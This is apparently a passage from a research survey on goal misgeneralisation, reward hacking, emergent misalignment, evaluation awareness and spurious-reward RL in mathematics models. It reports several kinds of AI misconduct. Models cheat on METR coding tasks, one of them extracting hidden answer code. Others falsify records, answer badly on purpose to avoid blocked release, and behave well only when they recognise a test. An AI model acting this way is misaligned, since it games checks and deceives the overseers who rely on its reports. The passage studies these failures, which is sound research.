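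Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to interpretations of a model's internal states that are not tied to its behaviour in a variety of situations. Their main example is belief. Suppose a probe finds an internal state that goes with sentences the model treats as true. The model might believe those sentences, or it might only accept them, as a lawyer may accept a client's story for a trial. Either state could influence what the model writes and show up in the probe. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the circumstances, because acceptance varies with what is at stake and belief responds to evidence, so one has to observe the model's behaviour across many contexts. In a comparison Friedman and Duede borrow from neuroscience, nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation.

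Friedman and Duede are writing about beliefs, desires and intentions, and their objection has less force against the modular-addition circuit. Nanda and colleagues knew the task, could check every answer and judged each intervention by its effect on the answers, so their interpretation was anchored in behaviour, as Friedman and Duede ask.

The objection matters more for Claude. Anthropic's method replaces parts of the model with simpler components that imitate them and traces the computation behind particular prompts. One would want to see Claude's behaviour on many sums before concluding that it generally adds this way. On this account, the last digit comes from an exact process and the rest from a rough estimate, so most of Claude's wrong answers to two-digit sums should be off by ten, with the last digit correct.

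## Rewarded behaviour with the wrong aim

A model that had learned quus would follow the wrong rule perfectly. A model can also learn the wrong aim. Researchers have seen this most clearly in games, where they use reinforcement learning to train an agent, a program that chooses one action after another. The agent can become a skilful player while pursuing an aim its designers never rewarded.

### Apples, shields and monsters

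*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game on a grid. The agent gets +1 for each apple it collects and −1 each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is therefore to collect shields while there are monsters on the grid, and apples once the monsters have gone.

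Shah and colleagues trained separate agents on episodes (rounds of the game) of 25, 100 or 200 steps. They then tested the agents on 200-step episodes and averaged the results over 100 episodes. The agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than the one trained on 200-step episodes. After the first 25 steps, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters, but the agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields it no longer needed.

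Monsters were almost always present during the agent's training, so a shield was almost always worth having. An agent that prefers shields only when there are monsters would have behaved much like one that always prefers them, and earned much the same reward. Unlike in the case of plus and quus, where the rewards are equal, the rewards here contained some evidence against the wrong aim, because the agent sometimes got a point for an apple and never got one for a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have scored well, so this evidence had little effect on training. The agent ended up between the two aims, with too strong a preference for shields but some interest in apples.

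Episodes of 100 steps include periods without monsters, when fetching a shield takes time away from collecting apples. The agent trained on these episodes played almost exactly like the 200-step agent. Once the monsters had gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The scoring rule was the same for every agent. The longer episodes fixed the problem because they included situations where the two aims earned different rewards.

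### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports a starker result from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates widely varied levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. In the training levels, however, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

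For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had mostly learned to run to the right. The coin did have some influence, since the agent missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated for an agent that could not see it.

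They then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising more reduced it further. An agent that always runs right can miss the coin only in the randomised levels, so when 2% are randomised it loses, on average, at most 0.2 of the 10 points available per level. That small difference in reward was enough to change what most agents learned.

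Variety did not always work so quickly. In a maze game, the researchers placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region with each experiment. Agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese, though no longer exactly to it.

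Even "run to the right" is an interpretation, because the agent's behaviour in training fits "go to the wall" just as well. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the two by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward is likely to follow from each position, gave its highest estimates next to the wall. Anyone who had examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent was aiming for the wall.

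In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour must have come from something else, such as the design of the network. The reward also doesn't determine which choice was correct, because that depends on what the designers intended.

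### Losing a skill and keeping it for another aim

A low score in a new situation may mean that the agent has lost its skill or that it is using it for something else. Shah and colleagues illustrate both with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It gains points for visiting the correct next sphere and loses points for a wrong one. During training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

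When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent moved around obstacles as well as before but followed the partner from one penalty to the next. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, although it could observe its past rewards and could in principle have worked out that the partner was wrong.

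Shah and colleagues call this second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. Under their definition, it occurs when a model could do the intended task in the new setting but instead behaves in a way that amounts to doing some other task well. "Could" means that a little extra training or a different prompt would get the model to do the intended task. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the model need not represent the other goal or want to reach it.

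Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a calculation. Let τ be the path that an agent takes in the new setting. They compare two probabilities for it:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible policies d

The first is the probability of the path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward. The second is its probability if it came from a policy that need not be pursuing anything. The weights η represent how plausible each reward function or policy was before the path was observed. If the agent earns little of the intended reward but the first probability is higher than the second, it has kept its skill and is pursuing something else.

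In a test on a small grid, the goal was moved and an agent went straight to the goal's old position. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that this agent was goal-directed. The probability was 0.0674 for an agent that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation is impractical in larger environments because there are too many possible rewards and policies.

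Goal misgeneralisation can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples, each with two unknown variables, in which the model asks the user for their values and then evaluates an expression. With one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the right values. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" and then gave the correct answer, 8. The examples fitted two rules, "ask for what you need to know" and "ask at least one question", and Gopher's behaviour matched the second.

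These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Models that work on the scorer

Reinforcement learning can teach a language model to please the scorer, much as it taught the CoinRun agent to run to the right. In training, pleasing the scorer usually goes together with doing the task well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) draw this comparison in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and give an example from a checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training. The prompt asked for a random odd number but included a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

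If the scorer has a flaw, a model may learn reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting how the reward is computed instead of doing the intended task. The CoinRun agent's reward fell when the coin moved, which revealed the problem, but a model that hacks its reward keeps a high score, so the score does not reveal the failure.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person needs for the task, not the time the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). If a model succeeds at half the tasks that take people two hours, its horizon is two hours, even if it finishes each in five minutes. According to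 Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that the group had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how the researchers treated such runs:

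| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. If the cheating runs are left out, it is 3 out of 6, or 50%. If cheating counts as success, it is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so the same task could lie beyond the horizon, exactly on it or well within it, depending on how cheating is counted.

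Each treatment rests on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating, or about what the test is for. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard practice, is reasonable if the question is whether the model did the work, but it underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Discarding the runs assumes that the remaining ones are representative, but no data remained for several of the long tasks that provide the most information about a high horizon, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success treats any route to a passing result as the ability under test, so the horizon mixes skill at programming with skill at finding faults in the test.

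METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The estimate of over 270 hours is also far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The rate of cheating is not a fixed property of the model, since the wording of the instructions can affect it. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI reviewed the evaluation before publication, though METR says the review did not change any conclusions.

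### The same hack under different instructions

Knowing that a model hacks its reward does not tell us what it will do elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied how reward hacking in programming tasks from Anthropic's own training affects a model's other behaviour. They taught the model about certain hacks, either by describing them in the prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents (invented articles and papers). They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks where the hacks worked, and tested it in situations unrelated to those tasks.

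*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the results, in which models that had learned to hack also cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to undermine oversight. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow fault spreads into generally bad conduct. When the training instructions presented hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to hack but did not become more widely misaligned.

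The scorer gave the same reward for a hack in both cases. One explanation for the difference is that a hack disobeys ordinary instructions, so rewarding it also rewards disobedience, whereas a model that hacks under permissive instructions is doing as it was told. Reward reinforces a response to a particular prompt, and the instructions are part of that prompt.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, then trained the model in an environment where it could pass by hacking. By the end, models that had learned to hack did so almost 100% of the time. The researchers scored misalignment by combining ten measures, including whether a model would frame a human colleague for violating financial rules. Over five training runs, models that learned to hack without special instructions scored between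 0.25 and 0.36. Those trained with permissive instructions scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

They also tried to teach the model the permissive view in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, and approved of its own hacks. But once it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never seen the documents. So the model could express a belief in many settings without that belief controlling what it learned next.

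Jose and Stastny did find an effect when they used another set of documents to associate reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that the results of an action determine whether it is right. Models that learned to hack then also gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the one between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one training environment, and their document training was small by the standards of AI companies.

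A second replication, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, gave weaker results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* covers four open models. When the prompt described the hacks, all four learned to hack under most training settings, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. In the most affected of these runs, the misalignment rate averaged 4.0% to 6.4% across several tests. In runs that used synthetic documents instead, two of the models learned to hack, and their average rates were between 5.7% and 12.8%. Much of this came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. The rate on that test was 65% in one run and 15% in another.

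Permissive instructions did not help in Golechha and colleagues' experiments. A prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. But they agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much. Together, the two replications support the claim that framing can change how a hack generalises, but not that it does so reliably across models and training methods.

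The wider misalignment may also still be present but harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to prevent the emergent misalignment that training on insecure computer code can cause. After they trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when they asked the same questions but told it to format its answers as Python code.

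Permissive instructions had a similar weakness. Models trained with them behaved well on standard questions, but prompts that resembled the instructions could bring the misalignment back, even when the prompts meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when the models trained on their own responses or on examples with written reasoning, both of which are closer to Anthropic's method. Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale training on examples, not reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over. Still, a low rate of misalignment on standard questions is weak evidence of how a model will behave on prompts that look more like its training data.

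### When penalised conduct disappears

If developers penalise a model for falsifying records and it stops, it may have learned not to falsify records, or only to avoid falsifying them when it expects somebody to be checking. The penalties would be the same in both cases. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a model with an undesired goal behaves exactly as intended throughout training because it knows its developers might otherwise shut it down.

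A simple formula shows why a falling rate is ambiguous. Let a be the proportion of test runs in which the model recognises that it is being scored, and suppose that it always behaves well in those runs. Let r be its rate of misconduct in the others. The test then measures

observed misconduct = (1 − a) × r

The result can fall because r falls, which is what the developers want, or because a rises.

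Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied it in OpenAI's model o3. They used tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as intended. During reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities, the share of these tests in which it said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The researchers also found that this awareness affected how often the model misbehaved.

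A follow-up, OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, looked at a broader habit. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about scoring or oversight that goes beyond what the scenario itself describes. They compared o3 at the end of its capabilities training with the version that OpenAI released, which had also gone through training to improve its conduct:

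| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording values that exceed a limit, under pressure to falsify them | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Answering questions when a high score would prevent the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The fall from 95.2% to 0.7% may be a success. If it came only from the model recognising the test, with r still at 95.2%, the formula implies that the model recognised the test in about 99.3% of runs. It wrote about scoring or oversight in only 2.7%, so it would have to have left nearly all of those cases unmentioned. OpenAI leaves open whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about scoring.

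The earlier version of o3 also shows that the formula is too simple. It metagamed in more than half of the runs and still falsified the records in nearly all of them. Thinking about a scorer leads to good conduct only if the model expects the scorer to reward good conduct. Training might therefore have changed what o3 expected without changing its aim or making it better at recognising tests.

In the test about the model's release, misconduct meant deliberately answering badly. Both misconduct and metagaming became more common in this test after the further training, so the training's effect varied between tests.

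Newer research on evaluation awareness is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of six models with publicly available weights, all of which represent evaluation and ordinary use differently in at least some layers. As with the probes discussed earlier, this does not establish that the difference affects their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. That conflicts with the result for o3, and the effect may well vary between models and tests. In practice, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

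Researchers can get better evidence by changing what a model believes about its scorer and seeing whether its conduct changes too. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, did this by training two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite contents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards a certain feature f, such as a compact way of writing loops in Python, and that another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the alternative. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure is

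grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the alternative

The gap ranges from −100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the other authority to 100 for one that always sides with the grader. The opposing authority matters because a model that had read only that the grader likes f might use f more often for another reason, for example because it inferred that users like f too or because the documents drew its attention to f.

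The researchers checked the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. This model's gap for the Python feature averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. They then applied the method to checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, where the gap tended to grow as training went on. The gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively flat and close to zero.

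They also repeated the record-falsification test with documents that described the grader as rewarding either honesty or completing the task at all costs. The early checkpoint behaved similarly with both, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. So by the end of capabilities training, honest behaviour on this test was poor evidence that o3 would be honest regardless of what was rewarded. The experiment did not cover o3 after its safety training, so it does not show why falsification later fell to 0.7%. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising misconduct might change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its preferences.

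For this reason, METR found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring. People noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, which suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if later models show far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a conventional pre-release test could not rule this out, since evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

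## Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's test score even when the reward has nothing to do with its answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. In one experiment, they assigned rewards by coin toss instead of checking the model's answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

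### Five ways to reward the same model

The model's accuracy before this training was 49.4%. Shao and colleagues trained separate copies on mathematics questions for 300 steps and changed only the rule for giving a 1 or a 0:

| An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
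| a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues report the same gains for correct and random rewards in their revised version of February 2026. The other three gains come from the first version.

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only the training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suggest that this could still teach the model something, because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones. A reward decided by a coin toss cannot teach the model in this way, because it does not depend on the answer.

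The effect depended on the model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little for most of Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and made some of them worse. The OLMo models improved significantly only with rewards for correct answers. Smaller models were also less likely to benefit from random rewards.

The effect of random rewards also depended on the test. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On the 2025 questions, which did not exist when Alibaba collected the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other kinds of reward changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The test has 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

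### One update with eight coin tosses

Shao and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for RLVR that compares each answer with other answers to the same question. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, describe the steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0.
3. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from rᵢ and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage:

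Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a faulty step in a rewarded answer is reinforced along with the rest.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and the first five are correct. If we give correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, the mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is 0.484. If we instead assign the rewards by coin toss and answers 2, 5 and 7 get a 1, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is again 0.484.

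| Answers | Correct? | Advantage with correct rewards | Coin | Advantage with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 4 | Yes | +0.77 | Tails | −0.77 |
| 2 and 5 | Yes | +0.77 | Heads | +1.29 |
| 6 and 8 | No | −1.29 | Tails | −0.77 |
| 7 | No | −1.29 | Heads | +1.29 |

Correct rewards make all the correct answers more likely and all the wrong ones less likely. Rewards assigned by coin flip make three correct answers less likely and one wrong answer more likely.

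The model's high share of correct answers does not explain why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues point out that when most answers are correct, most of the rewarded answers and most of the penalised answers are correct. Of the five correct answers, on average 2.5 get heads and 2.5 get tails. Heads has a probability of one half whether an answer is right or wrong, so the reward carries no information about correctness, and the expected advantage of every answer is zero.

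The expected reward J, which training is supposed to maximise, is also one half for every policy. The reward curve therefore stays flat, apart from chance variation, whether the model's answers get better or worse. But accuracy on MATH-500 rose in this experiment.

The model can change even when the average is zero. In a group of eight, the advantages are all zero only if all eight coins land the same way, which happens once in 128 groups. Every other group changes the model a little, in a direction that depends on the coins. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001. Each time, accuracy fluctuated at first, for a period that varied in length, and then rose. With a probability of 0, nothing changed, because every answer received the same reward.

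### How clipping could favour old habits

If the effects of random rewards cancel out on average, either the gains were luck or something other than the reward made the model change in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues suggest clipping, a safeguard in GRPO.

GRPO can make several updates from one batch of answers. Clipping limits how far those updates can move the model. Let ρ be the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let A be the advantage. The token contributes

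min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

to the quantity that training increases. The clip function replaces any ρ above 1 + ε with 1 + ε and any ρ below 1 − ε with 1 − ε. Once the probability of a token in a rewarded answer has risen by the proportion ε, there is nothing to gain from raising it further.

With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, a rise of only 0.002. A token with a probability of 0.8 can rise by 0.16, to 0.96. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches the limit, which would be 1.08.

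Above the limit, positive advantages no longer raise the token's probability, but negative ones still lower it. This holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so the effects of the random rewards no longer cancel out exactly. (There is also a limit on decreases, but this explanation relies on the upper one.) The model would then drift towards whatever it already tended to do. If that were a good way to solve mathematics problems, its accuracy would improve.

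To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. The run with clipping improved, while the runs without it did not show the same improvement within 650 steps. But when they repeated the runs without clipping from different random starting conditions, results varied widely, and some runs improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues reject the explanation. They calculated an upper bound on the bias from clipping and concluded that the bias provides no meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which does not in itself improve them, so a model that usually makes the same mistake would make it more often.

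### Mathematics written as code

Whatever the cause, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in its answers more often after the reinforcement learning. Before the training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained such code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output as well. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, predicted that the program would print 10.816653826391969, and gave the correct answer, 3√13.

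Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of answers contained code. If both success rates had stayed the same, the increase in code use would have raised accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the actual gain. This estimate is crude because the model may have been using code mainly for questions suited to it.

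Shao and colleagues then encouraged the habit directly by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. A version of OLMo2 already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was more accurate without code. Its accuracy fell with the wrong-answer and format rewards, but rose by 5.5 and 8.9 points when the researchers gave these rewards only to answers without Python. So a bias towards a model's existing habits helps only if those habits tend to produce correct answers.

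Changes in how often the model used code do not explain all of the gains. When answers containing Python received no reward, rewarding wrong answers still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by as much as before, but the format reward no longer helped. When correct answers were rewarded, the model first used more code and then gradually less, as its answers in ordinary language became more accurate. Two training runs could therefore raise accuracy by similar amounts while changing the model in different ways.

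The starting score may also have been too low. In a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers report raising the model's performance by 19.4% just by putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the official chat template, a set of markers that lays out a prompt as a conversation, made the base model much less accurate. Alibaba had not trained the base model on such conversations. Wu, Zhang and colleagues think much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from the model adapting to the template and regaining the accuracy it had without one.

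Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar concern about several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the reported scores with those in official releases and standardised evaluations. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least do better than putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

### Completing questions from their opening words

Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining gains mainly to contamination. Developers pretrain Qwen models on huge amounts of web text, which includes benchmark problems with their solutions. If a model has stored the answers, training that makes it recall them more often will raise its score, whatever the reward.

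The researchers tested whether models had memorized the questions by giving the models only the beginning of each one. One MATH-500 problem opens "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Mathematical skill would not enable a model to work out that the rest of the question is about 2²⁴. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

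The researchers repeated this with the first 60% of every question in six benchmarks and counted how often the model completed the question word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% for LiveMathBench, a newer collection.

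This is strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500, but not that it recalls an answer whenever it sees a full question. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which would make a stored answer wrong. But the model stopped using code when they retold the questions with a different story. It may have stored a way of handling familiar wording as well as particular answers.

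### Fresh arithmetic problems

To see what rewards do without contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. They called the resulting set RandomCalculation. One of its problems is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

which is about 8586.0004. The program produced the problems after the release of Qwen2.5, so their answers could not have been in its training data. Without further training, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models fell steadily as the calculations got longer, as one would expect if they were calculating.

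The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. When the researchers reversed the rewards, so that only wrong answers earned a 1, the model's ability quickly deteriorated.

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen's skill at mathematics can't explain why random rewards work on it, since such rewards should then have worked on fresh problems too. This goes a little too far, because the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of problems. RandomCalculation consists of long calculations, often with awkward decimals, while MATH-500 problems require the model to find a method first. A model that improves on MATH-500 by choosing a better method more often might not be able to improve on RandomCalculation in the same way.

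The AIME results avoid some of this difficulty because the 2024 and 2025 questions come from the same competition. Random rewards raised scores considerably on the 2024 questions, some of which the model could complete from memory, while flawed rewards in general helped much less on the 2025 questions. This is consistent with contamination, but 30 questions a year are too few to measure the difference well.

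### A circuit for stored answers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the original model with versions trained on spurious rewards, meaning rewards unrelated to good reasoning.

They first measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average pretraining penalty and is low when a model predicts a text well. Over 150 steps of training with wrong-answer rewards, the model's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the questions. In Llama and OLMo models, both measures rose.

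Next, they copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original then gave the trained model's correct answers. This worked well up to layer 20 but abruptly less well at layer 21. They also measured how much each layer's components affected the output, and the effect peaked at layers 21 and 22. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to this signal. They found no such pattern in Llama.

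They also increased or reduced the extra accuracy on contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening the activity of particular neurons in this circuit. They report removing the gains while leaving general reasoning intact. This is better evidence than the circuit's location alone, for the same reason that deleting five frequencies was good evidence about the modular addition network.

The weak point in Yan and colleagues' study is how they decided which questions the model had memorised. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, but this could also happen if the model had switched to code or learned the expected format. For MATH-500, they have separate evidence of memorisation, because the trained model also became better at completing shortened versions of these questions. The MinervaMath results are harder to explain. Yan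 and colleagues chose that benchmark because spurious rewards changed scores on it so much, yet in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of its questions.

Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that this gain came from the model adopting a better format and using abilities it already had, rather than from contamination.

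### Gains on uncontaminated problems

Chen, Li and colleagues report that random rewards also improved Llama models and QwQ, another model from Alibaba. The Llama result conflicts with the earlier finding that random rewards did not help Llama. They tested mainly on MATH-500, where the original Llama3.1-8B showed little sign of contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, notes that the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and treats the cause of the gains as unresolved.

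Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's accuracy at the start. When a coin flip decides each reward, a weak model that gets two answers out of eight right is rewarded for three wrong answers on average, compared with half a wrong answer for a strong model that gets seven right. Random rewards therefore do less damage to a strong model, which is more likely to improve. They also cite contrary work by Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and attributed the reported gains to features of the algorithms and evaluations.

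Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the explanation by giving two checkpoints of OLMo-2 the same answers and the same coin tosses. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's main pretraining and the other from slightly later, after Ai2 had begun to train it on more selective and task-focused text. The researchers generated the mathematics problems themselves, so the model could not have memorized the answers. They ran each combination 16 times.

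| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy at the start | Average gain (points) | Accuracy after the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

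The later checkpoint gained more on average from the same answers. The number of wrong answers that earned a reward was the same for both learners, so it cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that the gain also depends on abilities a model has but does not yet use reliably.

The averages deserve more attention than the best run, which scored 80.0%. That run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average gain over 16 runs. The other 15 gained an average of about 0.4 points. The last row of the table is more convincing, since the average gain there would still be almost 12 points without the best run. Selecting the best run also requires knowing the right answers, which random rewards don't provide.

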